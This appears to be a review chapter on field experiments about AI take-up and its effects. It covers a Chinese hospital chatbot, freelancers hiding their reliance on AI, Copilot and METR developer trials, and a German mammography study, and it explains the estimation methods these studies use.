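The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 points, from a control-group rate of 89%. Dividing this by take-up gives the effect on users:

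**4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points**

The 27-point estimate applies only to patients who use the chatbot when they get a link. The patients behind the other 83% of visits were older and less often employed, and might have responded quite differently. Chen and colleagues suggest that wide adoption could substantially change how much healthcare people use. If take-up rose to 50%, the same formula would give a 13.5-point fall in prescribing, assuming new users responded as strongly as existing ones.

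An effect of 27 points is also surprisingly large, given that about four-fifths of the conversations consisted of a single question and answer. It implies that prescribing fell from about 89% to 62% of users' visits, if they would otherwise have had the average rate. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool. If this led some of them to consult a different chatbot, or just to think harder about what to ask, the estimate wrongly attributes the result to the hospital's chatbot. Most patients had little experience with digital technology, so this probably didn't happen often. But because the estimate is calculated by dividing by take-up, which was low, a direct effect of just 1 point from the message would account for about 6 of the 27.

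The offer cut prescribing by about 10 points among doctors who considered patients' outside medical knowledge very helpful, compared with 3.5 points among the rest. A patient's decision to take advice from AI therefore has more effect if the doctor is willing to listen.

### Did the patients who declined miss out?

In this trial, a larger response did not clearly mean a larger benefit. The chatbot attached warnings to 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Patients' treatment moved in the same direction, and the offer raised the share of visits with a test by 2.7 percentage points, which implies a rise of 16 points among users. Total spending did not change significantly.

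Chen and colleagues attribute the slant to developers' efforts to avoid legal liability, since a company is more likely to be blamed for a harmful drug than for an unnecessary test. Six other language models showed the same slant when given the patients' questions, though their caution about drugs varied widely. Doctors in China are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the reduction was probably good for patients. The trial can't show how much, because its closest measure of health was whether patients returned to the hospital within two weeks. The offer reduced returns by 1.2 points, but the effect was only marginally significant and could reflect patients feeling less need for follow-up rather than being healthier.

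The effects, good or bad, were limited to users. Patients without a link got the same treatment whether or not their doctor also saw patients who had one. Older patients and women therefore got less of any benefit and less of the harm.

### Declining help when someone is watching

People may decline useful advice for several reasons. The Medicare trial suggests that some were unfamiliar with the technology, though they may also have underestimated what they could save. Laboratory tests suggest that people misjudge their own ability. Gallup finds that doubts about whether AI is useful or ethical are the biggest barriers to starting to use it at work. People may also know the advice is good but not want others to see them taking it.

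Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". After each answer, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. The job paid $10, and a human resources specialist's ratings would help decide who got a second job at double the pay.

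The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the ratings were supposed to reflect only how accurate they would be if they did the same task with AI again.

| Result (449 workers) | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
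| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not significantly more accurate, and the workers didn't get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly reversed 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden, their gain from AI fell to almost exactly that of the visible group.

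Concern about appearances explains only part of the under-use. Accepting every recommendation would have given about 85% accuracy. Even workers whose reliance was hidden scored about 6 points below that because they trusted their own judgment too often. Making reliance visible lowered accuracy by another 2.7 points, roughly a third of the visible group's total shortfall.

Almog investigated what workers feared by letting them choose a strength to highlight in public feedback on their profile. The share choosing confidence in their own judgement rose from 12% to 26% when the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. This suggests they worried about seeming unsure of themselves. But the instructions in that condition also reminded workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern employers, which could have prompted the answer.

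Half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible also knew that the specialist had heard about their good track record. Knowing this made no difference to how much they used AI. Some said the track record raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using AI less.

Workers' fear of being marked down for switching to the AI's answer was reasonable, judging by how they rated each other. When rehired workers rated other workers' profiles, with money depending on how accurate those workers would be next time, three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. The penalty could be rational, since people who switch often may have given more wrong first answers. But AI would be available in the next job too, so a weak first answer mattered less than it would for someone working alone.

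These results also affect how to interpret surveys of AI use at work. If workers avoid AI when a manager can see them using it, the rate of use partly reflects how closely a firm monitors its staff. Workers may also hide their use from researchers, and Almog cites evidence from a university survey that people under-report it.

### Accepting help that saves no time

People also use AI when it doesn't make them faster. *The efficiency-gain illusion* reports three studies, with 2,691 people in total, on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a short thank-you message. In the first study, 498 people could type questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o in a box below their answer. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer to use AI on 33%. On the easier versions of the tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

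The second study measured the benefit by randomly assigning 1,001 people to work alone or with AI. Another 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take.

| Average per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Mental effort alone (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
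| Mental effort with AI (1 to 7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds was not statistically significant, and on easy tasks AI made people 10 seconds slower. People predicted their own speed fairly well, but they expected tasks with AI to take half as long as they did. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, more than people had expected the whole task to take.

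AI still reduced mental effort, though by less than people expected. The researchers discarded 2.3% of AI-assisted answers as wrong or poor, compared with 4.7% of unassisted ones. Someone who wants an easier task more than a faster one could sensibly choose AI.

The randomised comparison is better evidence of how AI affected effort than the first study, where people chose whether to use it. AI users in the first study reported slightly more effort than non-users, which seems to contradict the randomised result, but people who found a task hard had more reason to ask for help. Neither study rewarded speed, and some participants used the chatbot only to check an answer or out of curiosity, so people may choose more carefully when their own time is at stake.

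Experience with AI did not correct the mistake about time. In the third study, 592 people could choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had just been required to use it on two other tasks chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had just worked alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster. Bick and colleagues suspect that AI use spreads from task to task in a similar way among workers, but here AI saved no time on the later tasks. The experiment followed people for only a few minutes.

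## Software developers who choose the tool, the tasks and the study

Most experiments on people's willingness to accept AI help lasted only minutes. Software developers use AI for hours at a time on work they know well, so they have more chance to learn where it helps. They also keep a record of every change to their code, which makes the effect easier to measure. In three company trials, developers who took up an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more work. But developers choose which tasks to do with AI and whether to join a study. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that by early 2026 these choices had distorted its trial so badly that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

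### Three company trials of Copilot

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials of GitHub Copilot, which began as a program that suggests code while a developer types. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave randomly chosen developers early access to it. The developers carried on with their usual work, and the researchers measured output by counting pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review.

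| Company | Developers analysed | Effect on users' weekly pull requests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 points |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,030 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined, giving precise trials more weight | 4,867 | +26% | 10 points |

The combined estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Copilot probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because developers submit no pull requests in most weeks and many in others.

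Take-up was slow at Microsoft, which only sent an email. After two weeks, 8.5% of the developers offered Copilot had signed up, and two reminders about five months later raised this to 42.5%. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage use, and take-up there levelled off at just over 60%. Copilot worked inside the software that developers already had, so trying it took very little effort, but 30% to 40% never tried it.

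Low take-up made the effect of the offer much smaller than the effect on users. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the offer raised pull requests by 3.9%, which corresponds to an effect on users of 22.2%. Dividing one by the other gives the average take-up during that period:

**3.9 ÷ 22.2 ≈ 18%**

By the end of the 29 weeks, 44% had tried Copilot, but many had only just started. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The researchers got the more precise figures in the table by adding later data and giving most weight to the weeks when use differed most between the two groups. The 26% would have been far too high as a forecast of what optional licences would do for a whole department, at least for the first few months.

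The 26% gain applies to developers who used Copilot because they were offered it, and it is unclear whether other developers would have gained more or less. Cui and colleagues point out that junior staff who still read every email might be the most likely both to respond to the offer and to benefit. But people who write little code might also respond quickly, and they have less to gain.

The researchers also compared developers before and after they started using Copilot, regardless of who had received a random offer, and estimated gains of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. If those figures are right, developers who started because of the offer gained more than other users at Microsoft and less than other users at Accenture. The two firms' methods could explain this. In an appendix, Cui and colleagues suggest that some Accenture developers may have used Copilot mainly to satisfy their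 managers, while Microsoft developers were freer to sign up because they expected to benefit. But the before-and-after figures may also be wrong, because developers chose when to start.

A fourth trial, also at Accenture, ended early when the company laid off 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Including this trial would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

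### Did junior developers gain more, or just use it more?

Microsoft's records include each developer's grade and time at the company. Cui and colleagues split the developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years.

| Developers at Microsoft | Take-up by the end of the data | Effect of the offer on pull requests | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter service | 82% | +15% | +39% |
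| Longer service | 72% | −5% | +13% |
| Junior grades | 79% | +13% | +40% |
| Senior grades | 74% | −8% | +7% |

The effect of the offer was clearly larger among newer and more junior developers. Cui and colleagues warn that this could reflect higher take-up as well as larger gains. Suppose Copilot raises every user's output by 20%, junior or senior. If 60% of juniors and 30% of seniors use it, the offer raises average output by 12% among juniors and 6% among seniors.

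Take-up can't be the whole explanation, though. If users in both groups had gained equally, the offer would have helped both, but the estimates for senior developers are slightly negative. Either seniors gained less, or chance lowered their estimates. The effects on users, which account for differences in take-up, also favour juniors, but these gaps could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 for length of service and 0.13 for grade).

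The gap by length of service may also be overstated, because the researchers count anyone who ever tried Copilot as a user. Longer-serving developers were more likely to stop using it after the first month, so their 13% figure includes people who had stopped. This doesn't explain the gap by grade, since senior and junior developers were about equally likely to continue.

Imas groups this study with experiments that gave people a specific task, but these developers were doing their normal jobs. If the juniors did gain more, AI assistance can have an equalising effect in ordinary work, although it did not in the Kenyan trial. One difference between the two is that Copilot, like the support agents' assistant, was built into the work.

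### Licences that engineers don't use

Chen and Stratton (2026) studied about 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Imas reports that only about half of the engineers had started using AI tools 18 months after their firm adopted them.

Chen and Stratton compare engineers whose firms adopted Copilot or Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, at different times. They date adoption from when a firm starts using a business licence. Coding activity rose by 8.5% and tasks took 8.7% less time, with no measurable fall in quality. These averages include engineers who never opened the tool, so they are closer to the effect of being offered it than of using it. With take-up of 50%, an 8.5% average rise would imply a rise of about 17% among users. Take-up was lower in the early months, so the implied effect would be even higher.

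However, firms chose when to buy licences. A firm that buys them while reorganising its engineering department may see an improvement that has little to do with AI. Some engineers may also have used personal accounts before their employer bought licences, which would make the measured effect too small. Chen and Stratton's estimates were slightly larger for senior engineers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

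### Experienced programmers on GitHub

Licence records show who could use AI, but not how much of their code it wrote. Daniotti and three co-authors (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They applied it to about 30 million contributions by 160,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions by US developers. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their functions and the most experienced developers for 27%.

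The researchers estimated the benefit by comparing each developer's output across quarters. Going from writing no functions with AI to writing 29% of them with AI was associated with a 3.6% rise in commits, the individual changes that developers save to a project. The rise was 6.2% among senior developers, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant change. Early-career developers therefore seemed to gain less, even though they used AI more. The researchers suggest that experienced developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

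This is roughly the opposite of the pattern at Microsoft, for several possible reasons. Someone new to Microsoft may have programmed for twenty years, so "short service" and "early career" describe different people. Microsoft's comparison is also based on offering the tool at random, whereas the developers on GitHub decided for themselves when to use more AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Who is using AI to code?*, an earlier version of the GitHub study, that their design is "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

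Errors in detecting AI-written code could also hide a gain among beginners because, as the researchers note, such errors make the estimated benefit too small. If beginners write fewer functions per quarter, their measured share of AI code will be noisier, and a real benefit will be harder to detect. The study suggests that beginners gain less but can't establish it. Imas cites a similar result from an internal evaluation at Google, in which more experienced developers gained more from AI.

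Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, note that developers are more likely to adopt a coding tool during a busy spell, so their output would look high just afterwards even if the tool did nothing. To account for this, they matched each new user with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

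As a check, the researchers applied the same method to GitHub Pro, a paid subscription with no AI features. In the first week, commits rose by 137% among new subscribers, compared with 87% among new Copilot users. After about five months, the increases had fallen to 14% for GitHub Pro and 36% for Copilot. For Docker, another tool without AI, the increase was still 23%. Docker may make developers more productive, but a good part of Copilot's 36% could come from the timing of adoption.

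Demirer and colleagues consider their Copilot estimates consistent with the company trials, but the agreement is fairly loose. They found that commits rose by 36%, compared with 14% in the trials, and pull requests by 11%, compared with 26%. The trials had wide margins of error and studied different developers, which could explain the gaps. Like the Microsoft trial, the study found larger percentage gains among people who had been producing less. Commits rose by 85% among the least active quarter of developers and by 21% among the most active.

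The choice of measure matters even more with agents, newer tools that can write and edit code across a whole project. Adopting agents that work alongside the developer raised lines changed by 741% and commits by 109%, but releases of finished software by only 20%, partly because people still have to review the code.

### A trial that timed real tasks

METR measured how long tasks took rather than counting code. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from projects they already worked on. The projects were open-source, meaning anyone can read their code, and METR asked for tasks that would take an hour or two. Before starting, developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. It paid them $150 an hour.

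Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Dubach (2026) recounts that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster. Developers could decline to use AI on tasks where METR allowed it, so the 19% is the effect of offering AI, with the offer made by task instead of by person.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from a small group using early-2025 tools on code they knew very well, and today's agents are far more capable. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it plausible that AI had slowed them down early in the trial but much harder to believe a few months later. The participant also withheld tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the trial overstated the slowdown.

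### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR paid the developers $50 an hour.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
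| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither group's time saving is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the returning group, whose result looks like a dramatic improvement, is missing six of the original 16 developers. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and considers the trial very weak evidence about the size of the change.

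Recruitment was one reason for doubt. More developers than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, so the trial was missing people who expected the most from AI. Cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off, so it is hard to tell how much of the reluctance came from enthusiasm for AI and how much from the lower pay.

Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. Random assignment can't correct for tasks that developers never submitted.

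Selection continued after METR randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they finish are easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is. Task time was also hard to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Counting the whole wait as work would understate the time saved.

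METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers. This conclusion depends on whether developers can tell which tasks AI will help with. In the first trial, they were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. Refusing to work without AI is good evidence that a developer expects to benefit from it or enjoys using it, but weaker evidence that it saves them time.

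### How much could the missing work matter?

The effect of withheld tasks depends on how much work is missing and how much time AI would save on it:

**saving on all work = (1 − w) × saving on submitted work + w × saving on withheld work**

Here w is the share of work that developers withhold, measured by how long it would take without AI. If the new developers withhold 30% of their work and AI would halve the time that work takes, their measured saving of 4% becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. The table shows the result for other assumptions, none of which METR measured.

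| Share of work withheld | AI saves 4% on it | AI saves 25% on it | AI saves 50% on it | AI saves 100% on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 14% |
| 30% | 4% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 15% | 27% | 52% |

The last column is an upper bound, because AI can't save more than 100% of the time a task takes. The 4% column is a lower bound if AI helps at least as much on withheld work as on submitted work. Under that assumption, if developers withhold 30% of their work, the true saving is between 4% and 33%. This range doesn't account for chance or for the developers who refused to join. Bounds this wide are not much use to a manager, but narrowing them requires more data or stronger assumptions.

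METR's survey doesn't show which row of the table is closest to the truth, because it measured how many developers withheld some tasks (30% to 50%) but not how much of their work they withheld. If 40% of developers each withhold a quarter of their work, only 10% is missing overall. METR thinks a minority of tasks were affected, which would limit the bias.

A small number of tasks can take up a lot of time. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks and one twenty-hour task, withholding the long one from a study leaves out 9% of their tasks but half their work. If AI would cut the long task to two hours and save 4% of the time on the others, it would save 47% of the time across all eleven. But the developer might never have done the twenty-hour task without AI. In that case AI has made extra work possible, and comparing two hours with twenty exaggerates how much time it freed up.

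*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated an overall time saving of 6% in the trial. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers may therefore have some ability to predict where AI will save more time, which supports METR's view that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains. But TFD does not report how uncertain these estimates are, and chose the one-hour threshold after trying several, partly because it gave a larger difference.

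TFD also roughly adjusts for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing. It also assumes that the missing tasks resemble those on which developers expected large savings, and that the missing developers resemble the one who gained most in the trial, whose estimated saving was 25%. Under these assumptions, the overall saving is about 20%.

The similarity to the illustration's 18% is a coincidence, since the illustration assumes much larger savings on less missing work. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large benefit, and half is a generous reading of METR's survey. Even so, 20% isn't an upper bound, because the adjustment relies on the tasks that developers submitted, which may include nothing like the twenty-hour jobs they kept back.

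### Evidence without a comparison group

Other METR work from 2026 uses surveys, transcripts and economic modelling, and gives much larger estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Respondents can honestly report a large gain in speed and a much smaller gain in value. Suppose AI lets a researcher build in one hour a data dashboard that would otherwise take ten, but the dashboard is worth only two hours of the researcher's time. The work is ten times as fast but only twice as valuable. Respondents may also overestimate the benefit, as the developers in the first trial did. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts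 could easily be overrepresented.

Transcripts of people working with AI rely less on memory, but they include only the tasks for which people chose AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions by seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Comparing these estimates with the time the staff actually spent gave savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these as a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower. Epoch AI, a research group that made a similar estimate for engineers using OpenAI's Codex, explains that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different, so the time needed to reproduce everything they made can overstate the time they saved.

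Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Several economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is as useful as before. Others at METR disagree with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The GitHub results are a reason for caution about assuming that each line is still as useful, because lines of code there grew far more than finished software. But GitHub's public projects may be a poor guide to a leading AI company, where the code serves research and doesn't need to be released as a product.

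None of these figures comes from a randomised comparison. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, updated in October 2026, still describes METR's later estimates as not reliable enough to establish the current gain. Developers in 2026 probably save substantial time, given that their tools have become much more capable, but the evidence on how much they save is poor.

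### Trials that developers might accept

METR is considering several new study designs. One would give developers a fixed set of tasks, so they couldn't withhold the ones they want to use AI for. But the result would then depend on which tasks the researchers picked. Tasks that suit many developers are also unlikely to require detailed knowledge of a single project, which the first trial's participants had.

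METR could also assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. Developers would no longer have to wonder, before submitting each task, whether they would be allowed to use AI on it, but many would refuse to take part if they might have to work for weeks without AI. The results would also be less precise, because the study would compare different people instead of tasks done by the same person.

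A shorter, more intensive trial with higher pay looks more promising, since giving up AI for a week is easier than giving it up for months. Developers could still postpone the tasks best suited to AI until the week ended. METR could ask each developer at the start for a full to-do list with time estimates, including the tasks they want to keep out of the trial. This would show how much work is missing and give a direct estimate of w.

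Randomly varying the pay would help researchers judge whether developers who refuse to join skew the results. Humlum and Vestergaard similarly varied the reward for answering their survey in Denmark. If developers who join only for $150 an hour save more time with AI than those who would join for $50, developers who refuse both offers may well save even more. If the two groups save about the same, the refusals are less likely to skew the results.

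## German radiologists who chose AI case by case

The developers in METR's trial held back tasks because they guessed AI would help with them. Radiologists in German breast screening had more information, because they could see part of the AI's assessment of an examination before deciding whether to read it with AI. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), analysed 461,818 women's examinations from this arrangement. In the raw data, examinations read with AI led to 16% more recalls for further tests and 8% more cancers found. After correcting for the radiologists' choices, the researchers estimated that AI raised cancer detection by 17.6% and left recalls about the same.

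### Two readers, a tag and an alert

The German programme screens women aged 50 to 69 who have no symptoms. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman's breasts. If either sees something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests such as ultrasound.

The study covered 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each examination, they could use either their usual software or a viewer with built-in AI from the German company Vara. The AI scored every examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looked. Nearly 60% of examinations scored very low, and the viewer tagged these "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the tag before opening the images.

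About 1.5% of examinations got a very high score, which could trigger an alert. Radiologists first read the images without help, and the alert appeared only if they judged the examination normal. It marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations, about two in five, had neither a tag nor an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues counted an examination as AI-supported if at least one of the two radiologists submitted their report in Vara's viewer. By this definition, 260,739 examinations were AI-supported and 201,079 were not. Only one reader had used AI in 59% of the AI-supported examinations, so the study doesn't show what would happen if both always used it.

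### Choosing the software after seeing the tag

The researchers had not expected the tag to affect which software radiologists used. During the study, they learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists read all the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer, which had a separate tab for them, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. These radiologists had practical reasons to switch. Suspicious cases go to the consensus conference, where notes made in different programs did not display together properly. For part of the study, Vara's viewer also lacked a zoom that enlarges all four images at once.

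The German radiologists used AI on the cases it classified as normal with high confidence. The chest X-ray experiments gave some reason to think that AI helps most in roughly the opposite situation, when a radiologist is unsure.

As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the group with AI and 53.3% in the group without. This small difference matters because radiologists found about 14 cancers per 1,000 examinations without the tag and only 0.2 per 1,000 with it. Even if using AI had made no difference to either kind of examination, the group with AI would have had 5.9 cancers detected per 1,000 and the other group 6.7, so AI would have appeared to reduce detection by 13%. Drivers who engage a driver-assistance system only on easy roads create the same kind of imbalance.

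Eisemann and colleagues therefore had to change their analysis plan. Changing a plan midway can let researchers pick whichever method produces the best result. The team had some protection against this because they chose the new method by testing several on simulated data, where they knew the true effect. Only one method was both unbiased and precise enough.

### How the correction works

To decide what to adjust for, the researchers drew a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which things affect which. Two parts of it matter most here:

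**presence of cancer → AI's tag → choice of software**

**reader set → choice of software**

A reader set is the particular combination of radiologists who read an examination, and the study had 547 of them. Some radiologists are more cautious or more skilled than others, so the reader set affects recalls and detection as well as the choice of software. The presence of cancer also affects detection. The reader set and the presence of cancer are confounders, meaning that they affect both the choice and the outcome, so they can make AI look helpful or harmful when it is neither.

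Researchers cannot adjust directly for the presence of cancer, because screening misses some cancers. But if cancer affects the choice of software only through the tag, comparing examinations with the same tag removes the resulting bias. Comparing examinations read by the same reader set adjusts for the other confounder.

The comparison uses a propensity score, which here is the probability that an examination ends up in the group with AI, given its tag and its reader set. Overlap weighting then gives each examination a weight equal to the probability that it would have ended up in the other group:

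**weight of an examination with AI = 1 − propensity score**

**weight of an examination without AI = propensity score**

For example, suppose one pair of radiologists recalls 60 women per 1,000 and another pair recalls 30, whether or not they use AI. Each pair reads 1,000 examinations. The first pair uses AI on 80% of them and the second pair on 20%. The group with AI then contains 800 examinations from the first pair and 200 from the second, so its recall rate is 54 per 1,000. The group without AI has the reverse mix, so its rate is 36. AI seems to raise recalls by half, although it doesn't change either pair's recall rate.

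With overlap weighting, each of the 800 examinations counts as 0.2 and each of the 200 as 0.8, so each pair contributes 160 weighted examinations to the group with AI and 160 to the group without it. The recall rate becomes 45 in both groups, and the false effect disappears.

This method gives the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. Reader sets that almost always or almost never used AI get very little weight, because they offer little basis for comparing the two. An older method, inverse propensity weighting, weights each examination by one divided by the probability of the choice actually made, so a few examinations with unlikely choices can get very large weights.

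With overlap weighting, the result mostly describes radiologists who switched between programs. It may not hold for those who avoided AI, whom a rule requiring AI would affect most. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results from inverse weighting after removing the most extreme scores, but this also removes many of the radiologists who avoided AI.

### Why adjusting for the tag alone is not enough

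The table shows the figures before and after adjustment. The rows that adjust only for the tag are calculated from the study's published counts, with the overall share of "normal" examinations (56.7%) applied to both groups.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted for the tag | 46.6 | 36.4 | +28% |
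| Recalls, adjusted for the tag and the readers | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for the tag | 6.9 | 5.6 | +23% |
| Cancers found, adjusted for the tag and the readers | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |

The group with AI had more of the easy examinations, which rarely lead to a recall or a cancer diagnosis. Adjusting for the tag removes that imbalance and raises the group's rates of recall and cancer diagnosis relative to the other group's. AI then looks better at finding cancer but much worse on recalls.

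The difference in recalls disappears only after adjusting for the readers too, which suggests that the radiologists who used AI most were already recalling more women. Most of the change is in the group with AI, where adjustment lowers recalls from 46.6 to 37.4. This is probably because some reader sets with high recall rates used AI almost all the time and so got little weight.

Adjusting only for differences between radiologists wouldn't be enough either. Radiologists typically contributed examinations to both groups, and some used AI for the easier ones, so their examinations with AI would still be easier than their examinations without it.

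The correction also reverses a comparison that matters a lot to patients, the share of recalled women who have cancer. In the raw data, this share was 14.5% in the group with AI and 15.6% in the group without. After adjustment, the figures are 17.9% and 14.9%. Someone who read only the raw data would conclude that AI causes more false alarms.

### How much doubt remains?

The 95% confidence interval for the rise in detection runs from 5.7% to 30.8%, and the interval for the change in recalls runs from −6.5% to +1.7%. The detection estimate stayed at 17.6% when Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and the presence of a supervising radiologist, and it was 19.0% when they adjusted for each reader individually. These adjustments account only for factors that the researchers recorded.

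A radiologist could also have chosen the software for an unrecorded reason. Each examination's group depended on where the radiologist submitted the report, so a radiologist could open the images in Vara's viewer, notice something odd, and finish the case in their usual software. Two examinations with the same tag and readers would then differ in how suspicious they looked. If this happened often, the study would understate the effect of AI on detection.

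The AI scored every examination, including those read without it, so the published counts allow a rough check of whether the most suspicious-looking cases were concentrated in the group read without AI. Among examinations not tagged normal, 3.7% of those read with AI and 3.3% of those read without it scored high enough for an alert. If anything, then, the most suspicious-looking cases were more common in the group read with AI, which would exaggerate the benefit. The imbalance may only reflect differences between reader sets, which the main analysis removes. Adjusting for the AI's score, and not just for whether it was low enough for the normal tag, would be a stronger test.

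The researchers also ran a placebo test. They replaced the use of AI with a placebo that could have no effect, kept the rest of the model, and checked whether the method still produced a difference. The difference was 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no bias remained. But the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to +11.6%. Correcting for a bias at the upper end of that range would lower the estimated benefit from 17.6% to about 5%, and correcting for one at the lower end would raise it to about 31%. The test also can't reveal a reason for choosing AI that the model leaves out, because the placebo is based on the factors in the model.

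The AI may have influenced some readings in the group without AI. A radiologist who cleared all the "normal" cases in Vara's viewer knew the AI had not been confident about the rest, and may have read them more carefully. That would make the measured benefit too small.

Some evidence for a real benefit doesn't depend on comparing the groups. Radiologists saw an alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their assessment in 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The diagnoses amount to 0.8 per 1,000 examinations with AI, most of the estimated gain of one per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That claim is too strong if the second reader had already flagged some of them, and the published counts don't show how often this happened. The alerts are still a good reason to believe that much of the gain is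 real.

Vara funded the study and helped design and interpret it. Three of the authors were Vara employees with stock options, and five others were radiologists who took part as Vara's customers. The researchers have published their data and code, so outsiders can rerun the analysis. The lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic, explains in an announcement by Vara (2024) that an observational study was feasible, reflected real practice and could produce results quickly. Hiding the tag until a radiologist had picked the software would have prevented this bias and kept most of those advantages.

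### The extra cancers and the "normal" tag

More than half of the estimated gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. AI raised its detection rate from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance.

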